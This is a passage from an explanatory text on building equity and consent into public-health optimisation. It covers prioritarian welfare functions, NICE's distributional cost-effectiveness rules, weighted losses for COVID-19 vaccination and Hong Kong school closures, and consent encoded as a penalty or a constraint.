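A gain to the better-off group raises the score only if m is below 1. Above 1, such a gain lowers the score, so levelling down counts as an improvement. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) reports that Eisenhandler and Tzur planned food bank deliveries with a formula that avoids this problem. They multiplied the total by one minus the Gini coefficient, which for two recipients is the same as setting m to 0.5. In the example, this gives 10.5 for P, 11.25 for Q and 10 for R.

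Uncertainty creates a harder problem, even for prioritarians. Suppose one policy is a coin toss that leaves one of two people at 70 and the other at 30, while another leaves both at 49 for certain. Each person can expect 50 on average from the coin toss, so the certain policy gives both worse prospects. But the sum of square roots is 14 for the certain policy and 13.8 for the coin toss, whichever way the coin lands. An agency that uses this sum as its equity function, but eliminates options with worse prospects for everyone, would reject the certain policy even though its own function always ranks that policy higher.

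Adler shows that any function satisfying the Pigou–Dalton condition faces this conflict. Adler would judge policies by how people's lives actually turn out, since one policy is then certain to have the better result. Others may return to the plain total because it avoids the conflict.

### Which groups to compare

So far the two groups have been fixed. Suppose that group A is the richer half of the population and group B the poorer half, and that half of each group is young and half is old. The averages for A and B could then conceal the following levels:

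| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer young | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Richer old | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Poorer young | 4 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Poorer old | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |

Maximin still selects Q if the agency compares income groups. If it compares age groups, P gives both young and old an average of 6.5, while Q gives the old only 3.75, so maximin selects P. If it compares all four groups, the lowest level is 4 under P, 3.5 under Q and 5 under R, so maximin selects R. Older people in both income groups do better under R than under Q, so R isn't levelling down here. Whether a policy is worse for everyone therefore also depends on which people the agency averages together.

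Silva and colleagues recommend that epidemic models include deprivation, race and ethnicity, household composition and occupation where possible, since these affect people's exposure and their ability to comply with restrictions. Dividing the population into more groups can reveal disadvantages hidden in averages, but it also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the estimates less reliable.

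Chen and Hooker see an advantage in social welfare functions because they don't require anyone to decide which groups to protect. Many fairness measures in machine learning do require this, since they compare error rates or approval rates between protected groups. A bank could instead estimate how much each applicant would benefit from a loan and add a social welfare function to its model's loss function. But this requires an estimate of each person's well-being, and most epidemic models and health agencies have only group averages.

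### Pandemic policies and the first vaccine dose

Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom (2021), in *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared three ways of valuing COVID-19 control, using a simplified model of the United States with two age groups and five income groups. Benefit–cost analysis adds up what people would pay to avoid the risk of dying. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, which rises more slowly at higher incomes. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people with low lifetime well-being. For each method, they calculated the largest share of a year's national income worth giving up to prevent all deaths from COVID-19. The prioritarian figures below use the alpha-fairness formula with α = 2, applied to each person's expected lifetime well-being.

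| | Costs fall hardest on the poor | Costs proportional to income | Costs fall hardest on the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit–cost analysis | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Utilitarian | 15.3% | 26.4% | 40.9% |
| Prioritarian | 10.6% | 20.3% | 38.2% |

If eliminating the disease cost 30% of national income, benefit–cost analysis would support it whoever paid, but the other two methods would support it only if the rich bore much of the cost. Giving priority to the worse-off reduces the amount worth spending because most of the people at risk are old, while in these scenarios only people under 65 pay, and many of them are poor. Unemployment benefits and similar transfers can therefore greatly strengthen the case for strict controls.

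The lockdown study by Adler and colleagues found much less disagreement. They simulated lockdowns that cut contacts by 50% to 90%, starting when COVID-19 patients filled either 30% or 70% of intensive care beds. The tightest lockdown with the 30% trigger came out best with the priority parameter at either 2 or 10, even though at 10 a benefit to someone half as well off counts about a thousand times as much. A conventional analysis in money gave similar results. Only a ranking based solely on the very worst-off differed. In this model, they are the youngest people to die at the end of the first year. A lockdown can't save them, so it affects their score only through its economic cost, which makes the 30% trigger look worse than the 70% trigger for moderately tight lockdowns.

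One study estimated the point at which a policy stops being worth its cost, while the other compared a few policies. That point can change a lot without changing which policy is best. The researchers also differed on who is worse off. Ferranna and colleagues count the old as relatively fortunate because they have already lived a long time. Adler and colleagues also take into account that older Americans spent much of their lives in a poorer country, which puts more of them among the less well-off and makes saving them more valuable.

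Ferranna and colleagues asked who should receive the first vaccine dose. They multiplied the reduction in each person's risk of death by the value that a utilitarian or prioritarian function assigns to reducing that person's risk. Among people aged 65 or over, the risk was 4.96% in the poorest fifth of the population and 3.51% in the next fifth. Under the utilitarian function, an equal reduction in risk is worth 1.48 times as much for an older person in the second fifth, because that person can expect a longer and more comfortable life. The second fifth therefore comes first, since 1.48 × 3.51 is 5.2, more than 4.96. Under the prioritarian function, the same reduction is worth only 0.66 times as much in the second fifth, so the poorest older people come first by a wide margin.

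Benefit–cost analysis gives the dose to an old person in the richest fifth, who would pay about $119,000 to avoid the risk. An old person in the poorest fifth would pay about $6,200, despite facing three times the risk. Many analysts avoid this result by using the same value of life for everybody.

The prioritarian function also puts the young poor ahead of the old rich, with adjusted values of 0.92 and 0.8. This ranking depends on the strength of the priority and reverses when the parameter is 1 instead of 2. The model ignores transmission, so it can't show whether vaccinating people with many contacts would save more lives.

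### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis compares a treatment's cost with the total health it produces. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis also estimates who gains that health and who loses health because the money is no longer available for other care. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, published rules for companies that want to submit such an analysis.

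NICE's *Support document* (2025) asks companies to divide the population into fifths by the deprivation of the area where people live. For each fifth, they calculate:

net benefit = QALYs gained from the treatment − QALYs lost from displaced care

Suppose a drug costs £18 million and produces 1,000 QALYs, of which 300 go to the most deprived fifth of the population and 100 to the least deprived. If other care produces a QALY for every £20,000, the drug displaces 900 QALYs. The standard assumption is that each fifth loses the same amount, or 180 here. The most deprived fifth then gains 120 and the least deprived loses 80, so the gap narrows by 200. Companies must also show what happens if deprived groups lose more. In NICE's "moderate" scenario, the most deprived fifth bears 24% of the loss and the least deprived 16%, and the gap narrows by 128.

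Companies may use other groups if they give evidence for doing so. Ethnicity would be the obvious choice for sickle cell disease, which in England mainly affects Black people. Dividing patients by deprivation alone could miss much of what makes that inequality unjust.

NICE doesn't allow companies to give extra weight to QALYs gained by disadvantaged people, or to use a function with an inequality-aversion parameter. The analysis describes the differences between groups, and a committee decides whether they are substantial enough to justify a higher cost per QALY. This keeps the measurement of inequality separate from the judgement about equity. But nobody has to state how much a reduction in inequality is worth, so two committees could treat the same figures differently.

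According to NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), committees had considered only two company submissions under the new rules by July 2026. For pembrolizumab, a treatment for cervical cancer, the committee noted several weaknesses in the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce health inequalities and that this could affect the acceptable cost. For zanidatamab, a treatment for biliary tract cancer, the committee concluded that the effect on inequality would be negligible, partly because of the number of eligible patients. NICE expects such analyses to remain uncommon because they need a lot of data and it intends them only for treatments where inequality is likely to be a large part of the case.

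## Combining values with weights: vaccination and school closures

The simplest loss that covers both burden and equity is a weighted sum of the two. Zarebski and colleagues built one for COVID-19 vaccination in Melbourne and found the best policy under many sets of weights.

### Vaccinating two age groups

The model has 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 people aged 70 or over. A policy consists of two numbers, the share of each group vaccinated before the outbreak starts. The vaccine makes 53.1% of recipients completely immune. The other recipients catch and spread the virus as easily as unvaccinated people, but their expected time in hospital after an infection is 62.7% shorter.

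How far the virus spreads depends on its basic reproduction number, or R0, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Zarebski and colleagues used 3.4 to represent Melbourne's Omicron period, from late 2021 to mid-2022, and also tried 1.5 and 9. At 3.4, even vaccinating everyone can't prevent an epidemic, because 46.9% of people still lack immunity and each early case infects about 1.6 others on average (3.4 × 0.469). At 1.5, each early case infects about 0.7 others, so the outbreak dies out.

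The model measures harm in expected days in hospital.

| | Under 70 | 70 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 infections, unvaccinated | 2.5 | 79 |
| Per 1,000 vaccinations | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Infection is about 31 times as harmful for an older person as for a younger one. The vaccine is three times as harmful for the younger person, mainly because it occasionally causes heart muscle inflammation in men under 30.

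The loss has three terms. Total burden is the number of hospital days from infections and side effects combined. Infection inequality compares each group's hospital days from infection with the days it would have if everyone in the city bore an equal share, then adds the two differences, ignoring their signs. Side-effect inequality does the same for hospital days caused by the vaccine.

If everyone receives the vaccine, for example, side effects cause 1,503 hospital days among younger people and 69 among older people. Equal shares would be 1,382 and 190. Each group is 121 days away from its equal share, so side-effect inequality is 242 days. It falls to zero when the share of younger people vaccinated is a third of the share of older people vaccinated, since each younger recipient has three times the expected harm. (The article's text prints the ratio of young to old as 1/3, but the parameters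 in its table give 3.)

Zarebski and colleagues rescale each term to run from 0 to 1, then combine them:

loss = (1 − a − b) × total burden + a × infection inequality + b × side-effect inequality

The weights a and b can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The optimiser is a grid search, which calculates the loss for every policy on the grid. Each group's coverage runs from 0% to 100% in steps of 2 percentage points, so there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 policies to compare.

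### Which policy wins

The table shows the best policy when the loss contains only total burden, and when it gives 99% of the weight to infection inequality and 1% to total burden.

| R0 | Total burden only | 99% on infection inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | All older people, and enough younger people to prevent a large epidemic | All older people, and more younger people than that |
| 3.4 | Everyone | Everyone |
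| 9 | Everyone | All older people, no younger people |

At 3.4, the two values do not conflict. Vaccinating younger people helps them directly and also protects older people by slowing the spread, which narrows the gap.

At 9, the virus spreads so easily that vaccinating younger people gives older people little protection. The optimiser then withholds vaccine from the young because vaccinating them would widen the gap in hospital time between the two groups. If everyone without full immunity catches the virus, a thousand vaccinated older people can expect 13.8 days in hospital between them, while a thousand younger people can expect 2.5 days without the vaccine and 0.4 with it. Vaccinating the young therefore increases the gap from 11.3 days to 13.4. Leaving them unvaccinated is levelling down, because they spend more time in hospital and older people gain nothing.

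At 1.5, once coverage is high enough to prevent a large epidemic, further doses for younger people cause more harm than they prevent overall, but they give some added protection to older people whose vaccination failed. Zarebski and colleagues suggest that both this policy and the withholding of vaccine at 9 could breach the principle of non-maleficence. The policy at 1.5 seems easier to defend, since vaccination programmes often ask low-risk people to accept a small risk for others. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether those people agreed to it, and the researchers acknowledge that the loss contains no information about consent or coercion.

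These conflicts arise only when infection inequality has nearly all the weight. With no weight on side-effect inequality, values of a up to 0.95 give the same total burden as a loss with no equity term. Zachreson and colleagues therefore say that equal outcomes and total health conflict only in "ethical edge cases" for COVID-19 vaccination.

Side-effect inequality seems to matter at much lower weights. Once b passes about 0.1, the optimal plan vaccinates fewer younger people at all three values of R0. At an R0 of 3.4, their coverage drops from 100% to about a third, and more people in both age groups catch the virus. If b is 1, vaccinating nobody ties for the lowest loss, since nobody has side effects. Zarebski and colleagues avoid such ties in their extreme cases by keeping 1% of the weight on total burden.

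A shortage of vaccine makes conflict over infection more likely. In a preprint of the study, Zarebski and colleagues also modelled a supply of one million doses, enough for a fifth of the population. Minimising total burden gives 605,000 doses to older people and 395,000 to younger people. When a is above about 0.8, the optimiser leaves those 395,000 doses unused, because there are too few to protect older people indirectly. When b is above about 0.5, it spreads the doses across both groups and leaves many older people unvaccinated. Using every dose while keeping side effects equal would mean vaccinating only about 48% of older people and 16% of younger people. The published article replaces this scenario with the ones for R0 of 1.5 and 9, although governments most need help with allocation when they have too few doses.

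### What the weights mean after rescaling

The rescaling makes it hard to tell whether a threshold of 0.95 is more extreme than one of 0.1. With R0 = 9 again, and the same assumption that everyone without full immunity catches the virus, total burden varies across all policies by about 47,000 hospital days, infection inequality by about 72,000, and side-effect inequality by only 364. Rescaling makes these three ranges equal.

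With a weight of 0.95 on infection inequality and 0.05 on total burden, one day of infection inequality counts as much as 12 or 13 days of total burden. With a weight of 0.1 on side-effect inequality and 0.9 on total burden, one day of side-effect inequality counts as much as about 14 days of total burden. The two thresholds are almost the same in hospital days, so the rescaling largely explains why infection equity was found to conflict with total burden only at extreme weights, while side-effect equity conflicted with it at small ones.

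Equal weights on the rescaled terms imply that removing all side-effect inequality matters as much as the whole difference between the best and worst epidemics. Few people would think that 364 days of unequal side effects matter as much as 47,000 days in hospital. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting to deal with this. Decision makers consider both the difference between the best and worst options on each criterion and how important that criterion is in general. Someone who cares deeply about side effects could still give them a low weight because the policies differ so little in that respect.

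Rescaling by range can also let a useless option change the choice, as confining the whole town did in the quarantine example. Suppose an agency weights burden at 0.6 and inequity at 0.4, and is choosing between two policies.

| Policy | Burden | Inequity | Loss with X and Y only | Loss after adding Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 14 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Z | 30 | 4 | – | 1.0 |

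With only X and Y, X has the lower burden and the higher inequity, so its rescaled values are 0 and 1, and Y's are 1 and 0. X ranks first because its loss is 0.4 and Y's is 0.6. Policy Z is as inequitable as X and has three times the burden, so nobody would choose it. But adding Z widens the range of burden from 4 units to 20. Y's rescaled burden drops to 0.2 and its loss to 0.12, so Y now ranks above X, whose loss is still 0.4.

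The weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the exchange rate between inequity and burden has changed. A unit of inequity counts as much as 1.33 units of burden when there are two policies, and 6.67 when there are three. Moving from X to Y adds 4 units of burden and removes 2 of inequity, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of inequity counts for more than 2 units of burden.

*PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on methods for scoring options against several criteria, tests the same effect. Adding an option worse than all the existing ones on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs of existing options. The paper also proves that this can't happen if the modeller fixes the ends of each scale in advance. Even then, the choice of ends can change the winner. If the burden scale runs from 0 to 30 and the inequity scale from 0 to 4, Y beats X with or without Z. If the inequity scale runs from 0 to 20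 instead, X wins.

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, looked for such instability in 27 published examples of multi-criteria ranking. They made each lower-ranked option slightly worse and checked whether the top choice changed. It stayed the same in 26, but the changes were too small to stretch a scale as much as Z does. When they split each problem into smaller comparisons and rebuilt the ranking from the results, 13 of the 27 were inconsistent.

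Researchers disagree about whether reversals are a fault. According to Cabral and colleagues, some think a reliable method should never produce them, while others reply that there is no true ranking to discover and that rough data leave the order partly undetermined. That reply may be right when people can only say which option is better, but it doesn't apply to X and Y, because their figures are exact and adding Z gives no new information about either.

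### Why the best policy changes suddenly

In the vaccination study at R0 = 3.4, nearly every set of weights selects either vaccinating everyone or vaccinating about a third of the young, rather than a policy in between, such as vaccinating two-thirds of the young. The best policy therefore stays the same under a wide range of ethical views, but near the threshold, a small change in a weight can mean that nearly three million fewer people are vaccinated.

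If all older people are vaccinated, side-effect inequality rises linearly as coverage of the young increases from a third to 100%. If each extra vaccination also reduced total burden by the same amount, the loss would change linearly too, so unless it is flat, its lowest point would be at one end of that range. If later vaccinations prevented more harm than earlier ones, policies in the middle would do even worse.

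With diminishing returns, the best policy can change gradually as the weights change. The first vaccinations prevent a lot of harm and later ones prevent less, so a higher weight on side effects makes it worth stopping a little earlier. This is probably why Zarebski and colleagues found a smoother transition at R0 = 1.5, where further doses achieve little once enough have been given to prevent an epidemic.

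A weighted sum can fail to select a compromise even when no other policy beats it on both values. Suppose there are three policies, with the terms already on a common scale.

| Policy | Burden | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

C has less inequality than A and less burden than B, so neither is better than C on both measures. But if the two weights add up to 1, C always has a loss of 6. A's loss is 10 times the weight on inequality and B's is 10 times the weight on burden, so at least one of these losses is always 5 or lower, and no choice of weights gives C the lowest loss.

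This is easier to see on a graph with burden on the horizontal axis and inequality on the vertical axis. All points with the same loss lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the loss means sliding the line towards the bottom left as far as it can go while still touching a policy. Whatever the slope, the last policy it touches will be A or B (or both), because C lies above and to the right of the line joining them. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes software for exploring such trade-offs, calls options like C "unsupported".

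If all the weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always efficient, meaning that no other option is better on one value without being worse on another. But weights can reach every efficient option only if the set of achievable outcomes has no dents like the one that contains C. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of engineering structures, gives both theorems and notes that many applications don't meet this condition. A short list of policies rarely meets it either.

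An agency that wants C can set a limit instead of a weight. If it minimises burden while keeping inequality at or below 7, A is ruled out and C beats B. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) calls this the ε-constraint method and notes that varying the limit can reach options that a weighted sum misses. The agency could also square each term before adding them, so that a very bad result on one value counts disproportionately. With equal weights, C then has the lowest score, 36, against 50 for A and B. But *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out that such changes add parameters that someone must also justify.

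Missing C isn't obviously a mistake. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an expected 5 on each measure, which is better than C's 6 on both. An agency that makes many similar decisions could alternate between A and B and do better on average than if it always chose C. A government that decides once for a whole country can't average over many decisions. If it tossed a coin, it would end up with a 10 on one of the two measures either way, and C may be the only policy that people on both sides would accept.

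### School closures in Hong Kong

Young, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of school closures during an Omicron epidemic in Hong Kong*, used weights to compare different kinds of harm. Hong Kong's Omicron wave began in January 2022, and officials stopped face-to-face teaching for most of the period until mid-April. Primary schools lost 64 days and secondary schools 62. When primary schools reopened, pupils needed a negative rapid test each day.

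The researchers fitted a model of the epidemic to hospital records and then removed the school measures. The model estimated 8,438 deaths with the measures, close to the recorded 8,434, and 13,143 without them. They put the reduction at 35% for deaths and 17% for hospital admissions. (Their discussion section gives 55% for deaths, which is the same difference as a share of the lower figure.)

Most of the deaths prevented were among old people, although the measures applied to children. Closing schools slowed the spread into the wider community and flattened the peak in hospital admissions. The model assumes that severe illness becomes more likely when hospitals are overloaded, so delaying infections can save lives even if those infections still happen. The real effect may have been smaller, since people might have avoided one another more in a worse epidemic. The model also leaves out the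 extra contacts children may have had outside school during the closures.

Young and colleagues then searched for better policies. Each policy has three triggers, which are the levels of infection prevalence at which primary schools close, secondary schools close, and daily testing starts. The triggers ranged from 0.1% to never acting. The loss combined deaths, infections and disruption, with weights that varied in steps of 0.1.

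| Combined weight on deaths and infections | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 60% | All three measures at the lowest trigger |
| 40% to 60% | Increasingly open schools, with daily tests to limit infections |
| Below 40% | Daily tests only, with a rising trigger as the weight falls |

As the weight on disease increases, the preferred policy adds testing first, then primary school closures, and finally secondary school closures. Testing alone, at its lowest trigger, reduced deaths by 18%, even though the tests detected only about half of infections. Adding strict primary closures increased the reduction to 31%, with no secondary school days lost. Primary closures prevented more disease than secondary closures partly because there were more primary pupils (about 500,000, compared with 330,000) and each had about twice as many contacts.

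The study reports disruption in days of closure, not in days lost per pupil. If the loss treats a day of closed primary schools as equal to a day of closed secondary schools, it undercounts the disruption from primary closures, which affect about 50% more pupils. If the loss accounted for this, primary schools would probably still close first because of the difference in contacts, but the weight at which they closed could change.

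The best policy also depends on how the loss divides up harm. Giving deaths, infections and disruption equal weights puts 67% of the weight on disease, because two of the three terms measure it. The best policy is then the strictest one available, though a person who chose equal weights might think of them as a moderate position. If the loss had one term for disease and one for disruption, equal weights would put 50% on disease, which falls in the middle row of the table.

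The two disease terms can also favour different policies. When disruption has a weight of 40%, the optimiser closes secondary schools if infections have more weight than deaths, and keeps them open if deaths have more. Closing them prevents many infections among teenagers but does less to protect old people, who are most likely to die. When the researchers replaced deaths with years of life lost, the optimiser chose closures only at a higher weight on disease.

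The disruption term contains another set of weights. Young and colleagues weighted missed school days and testing days in a ratio of 8 to 2, to reflect an emphasis on education and local acceptance of testing. If both kinds of day are on the same scale, one missed day counts as much as four testing days. Suppose one policy has 10 missed days and 20 testing days, and another has no missed days and 80 testing days. At 8 to 2, their disruption scores are 12 and 16, so the first is better. At 9 to 1, the scores are 11 and 8, so the second is better.

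The support for this ratio is thin. As evidence of local preferences, Young and colleagues cite a news report about Hong Kong's plan to test all its residents, which doesn't show how parents would trade a day of school against four days of testing. They tried other ratios in a sensitivity analysis, but the main results vary only the three outer weights, so a reader could easily miss that the fixed inner weight is also a value judgement. A survey of parents might give a better figure, although such surveys have their own problems.

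### Does equity cost lives?

Young and colleagues found a clear trade-off between preventing disease and keeping schools open, but the evidence on equity and total health is more encouraging. In *Equity considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation modelling*, Rumpler and Lipsitch (2024) reviewed models of who should receive the first COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 251 papers their search found, only 6 reported results by group in a way that met their criteria. They found 6 more by following citations.

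These 12 studies often found no trade-off between equity and total benefit, or only a weak one. In half of them, the policy with the greatest total benefit either gave priority to disadvantaged groups or helped them most. In a study of nine American cities, for instance, giving priority to the most disadvantaged people by age, race, occupation or income reduced both total deaths and the differences between groups. The main reason is that disadvantaged people often had a higher risk of dying, so each dose given to them prevented more harm.

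How a loss function ranks vaccination policies depends on what the modeller means by equity. One study, led by Rumpler, compared vaccinating Americans aged 65 to 74 with vaccinating front-line workers. Vaccinating the older people saved more lives in every racial and ethnic group, although fewer of the doses went to people who weren't white. A loss with a term for equal access to vaccine would penalize the policy for that distribution of doses, while one with a term for equal protection from death might not. Rumpler and Lipsitch recommend reporting both doses and health outcomes for each group, which would let readers apply their own measure of equity.

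They include a study by Stafford, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), *Retrospective Analysis of Equity-Based Optimization for COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation*, among those in which equity and total benefit go together. The study supports that view in one respect, because minimising deaths in Oregon would have required a lower minimum age for vaccination for people of colour than for white people, since people of colour were dying at younger ages. But Stafford and colleagues also found a clear trade-off between equity and total benefit when vaccine was scarce. The table compares their optimal policies with random vaccination, with inequity measured as the relative difference in death rates between white people and people of colour.

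| Share of population with a dose | Deaths averted: minimising deaths alone | Deaths averted: minimising both | Inequity averted: minimising inequity alone | Inequity averted: minimising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 57% | 81% | 56% |
| 20% | 89% | 83% | 85% | 71% |
| 30% | 97% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

With doses for 10% of the population, minimising inequity alone averted only 16% of deaths. Nearly all the doses went to younger people of colour, who had the largest relative disadvantage but a much lower risk of dying than older people. As a result, more older people died, including older people of colour. Minimising deaths and inequity together gave about 73% of the doses to older people and 27% to younger people of colour, and averted almost as many deaths as minimising deaths alone. So minimising a weighted sum can produce a compromise when the available policies allow one.

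These findings are compatible. A government that starts with a single age limit for everyone may be able to save more lives and reduce inequity at the same time. Once it has made all the changes that do both, reducing inequity further means more deaths. A study that compares a few realistic policies will tend to find changes that do both, while an optimiser that minimises inequity alone will go well past the point where deaths start to rise. That point comes sooner when vaccines are scarce, both in Oregon and in the Melbourne preprint.

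More recent work also suggests that the first improvements in equity can require little sacrifice in overall health. Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju (2025), in *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation*, greatly reduced differences in outcomes between groups with a negligible increase in total disease. Adding equity to the optimiser achieved very little, however, if the epidemic model ignored the differences between groups. *Optimizing vaccine site locations while considering travel inconvenience and public health outcomes* even found that penalising the gap between the most and least vaccinated areas averted more infections, perhaps because it left fewer places where the virus could spread easily.

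COVID-19 may be an unusually favourable case, because the people most likely to die are also an efficient group to vaccinate. Zarebski and colleagues expect a stronger trade-off when low-risk people cause most of the transmission. They cite a model of H1N1 influenza in the United States, in which the best strategy was to vaccinate children, who were unlikely to become seriously ill but passed the virus to many others. That strategy reduces infections overall but gives no direct protection to the people most at risk.

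## Consent: a term, a constraint or neither

At an R0 of 1.5, the Melbourne optimiser allocated vaccines to some young people mainly to protect others. Whether they consented doesn't change how many days anyone spends in hospital, so it isn't obvious where consent belongs in a loss function.

### What consent changes

Consent is a person's informed and voluntary permission for something that affects them, and it is valid only if that person has the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* calls it a legitimacy requirement. A doctor may not substantially intervene in a competent adult's body without that adult's consent, even if other doctors recommend the intervention and other people would benefit. *Consent in Clinical Research* explains this in terms of rights. Valid consent waives a right, so an act that would have wronged the person no longer does,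 even though the act itself, such as a surgeon's incision, is the same.

Unlike providing a benefit, respecting a refusal can make an outcome worse. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, at the risk of injury or death. A doctor who maximised years of life would transfuse them by force, but their refusal is binding even when respecting it makes their lives worse. Even if making one's own choices is part of a good life, no theory of well-being implies that it always makes a patient's life better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

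Consent is also specific to particular acts. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use recordings to narrate audiobooks. A speech model trained on those recordings could also produce political endorsements in the actor's voice, which the actor never agreed to. People can usually withdraw consent too, so a count of who agreed when the optimiser ran may be out of date by the time the policy starts.

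### Three encodings

A clinic can vaccinate 1,000 people, of whom 900 agree and 100 refuse, and each vaccination prevents an average of 0.1 days in hospital. Adding a term that rewards the share of people who agree would not rule out forced vaccination, because that share is 90% whether the clinic vaccinates only the 900 or everyone. Vaccinating everyone would still score higher because it prevents 10 more days in hospital.

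Penalising each forced vaccination would be better. If the penalty equals 0.2 days in hospital, the clinic does not vaccinate the 100 people who refused. If a deadlier strain arrives and each vaccination prevents 0.5 days, the same penalty is too small and the clinic vaccinates them by force. A modeller who thinks the refusals should still count has to keep raising the penalty as the benefit of vaccination rises.

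A constraint avoids this by ruling out any plan that vaccinates someone who has refused. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights of this kind side-constraints. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* discuss a sheriff who can protect innocent people only by killing an innocent man. Nozick's constraint forbids killing but doesn't require preventing killings by others, so the sheriff doesn't face conflicting constraints.

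A consent constraint need not be absolute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". A refusal could be binding only while the danger to others stays below some level, which somebody would have to choose.

The constraint also depends on how the clinic obtains agreement. Suppose the clinic leaves the side effects out of its leaflet, and 950 people agree instead of 900. An optimiser that can choose the leaflet will choose the misleading one, because it makes more people eligible. The data show that 950 people agreed, but not whether they understood what they agreed to.

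A third encoding uses a stand-in for consent, such as a rule that no group may end up worse off than without the policy. This is convenient because a model can check it without input from anyone. But it would allow a forced transfusion that saves a patient's life, and it would stop a healthy person from donating a kidney to a stranger. The rule resembles what philosophers call hypothetical consent, a judgement that someone would agree if they could. That is a reasonable basis for treating an unconscious patient in an emergency, but a much weaker one when the people affected are awake and nobody has asked them.

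### Infecting some people to protect others

The three encodings give different results in a model from *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues, 2024). The model covers temporary measures, such as distancing, against a disease that leaves people immune once they recover. Measures that are too weak let more people than necessary catch the disease, while measures that are too strong leave few people immune, so a second wave can follow when the measures end. The best policy in the model allows just enough infections for herd immunity, the point at which each new case infects no more than one other person on average.

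If everyone is alike and R0 is 1.5, about 58% of people catch the disease without any measures, while herd immunity requires only 33% (1 − 1/1.5). The ideal reduction in transmission is

1 − ln(R0) ÷ (R0 − 1)

or about 19%.

When groups differ in how much contact they have, many distributions of infections produce herd immunity. Minimising total infections may mean that some group has more infections than it would have had with no policy. Kollepara and colleagues compare this to the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train from several people towards fewer.

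We can apply their equations to an imaginary town of 100,000 people where a disease has an R0 of 1.28. A busy group of 20,000 has about 35% more contacts per person than the other 80,000, and people meet at random in proportion to how many contacts they have. The table shows how many people catch the disease.

| Policy | Busy group | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 9,340 | 29,840 | 39,180 |
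| Minimise total infections | 14,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Count busy people's infections double | 0 | 25,450 | 25,450 |
| Minimise total, with no group worse off | 9,340 | 8,470 | 17,810 |

Busy people are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on, so making one of them immune slows the spread about 1.8 times (1.35 × 1.35) as much as making someone else immune. The total is lowest when only busy people get infected, but 4,660 more of them then get infected than if the town did nothing.

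Kollepara and colleagues measure the severity of the conflict as follows:

severity = sum of all increases in infections ÷ sum of all decreases

For the town this is 4,660 ÷ 29,840, or about 0.16 infections caused for each one prevented. In the paper's own two-group example, doubling the weight on the group whose infections rose led to a best policy that reduced infections in both groups. The same happens in the town, because 2 is above the threshold of 1.8, but total infections rise from 14,000 to 25,450. Using the stand-in as a constraint also protects the busy group from a net increase, with only 17,810 infections in total. No weight would single out that policy, because the loss changes linearly between the two extremes.

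Kollepara and colleagues then used a Dutch survey of contacts between six age groups. They minimised infections with equal weights and with weights based on the fatality rates of three pandemics. The table gives the highest severity they found in each case, across a range of R0 values.

| Weights based on | Infections caused per infection prevented | Deaths caused per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
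| Equal weights | 0.175 | – |
| COVID-19 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| 2009 influenza | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| 1918 influenza | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Equal weights produced no conflict at most values of R0. Weighting by fatality made the conflict over infections worse, because infections among teenagers and older children then counted for little and the optimiser used them to build immunity. The choice of weights can therefore create a conflict as well as remove one. The researchers present these figures as illustrations, since the fatality rates are rough and the model fits influenza and COVID-19 only when no new variants emerge. They add that in practice people may be unwilling to increase their contacts.

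A modeller could also give more weight to an infection that the policy causes than to one it fails to prevent. One reason, suggested by Zarebski and colleagues, is that harms from an intervention are easier to predict and to attribute to the people who chose it. At a severity of 0.55, the policy still looks better than doing nothing until a caused infection counts as much as about 1.8 prevented ones. For the town, the threshold is 6.4.

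None of these numbers depends on what anyone agreed to. Suppose all 20,000 busy people oppose the plan that minimises total infections, and the other 80,000 people support it. A term that rewards agreement would count 80% agreement, even though everyone whose risk the plan raises objects to it.

Suppose 10,000 of the busy people volunteer for extra exposure, and the other 10,000 refuse and keep their original 47% risk. About 4,670 of those who refused catch the disease. If 9,330 of the volunteers also catch it, the total is still 14,000. The stand-in rules out this plan because the busy group as a whole does worse, but a consent constraint could allow it, since only volunteers face extra risk. The plan would also have to isolate the other 80,000 people completely, which the loss leaves out because it counts only infections. A consent constraint would require their agreement too.

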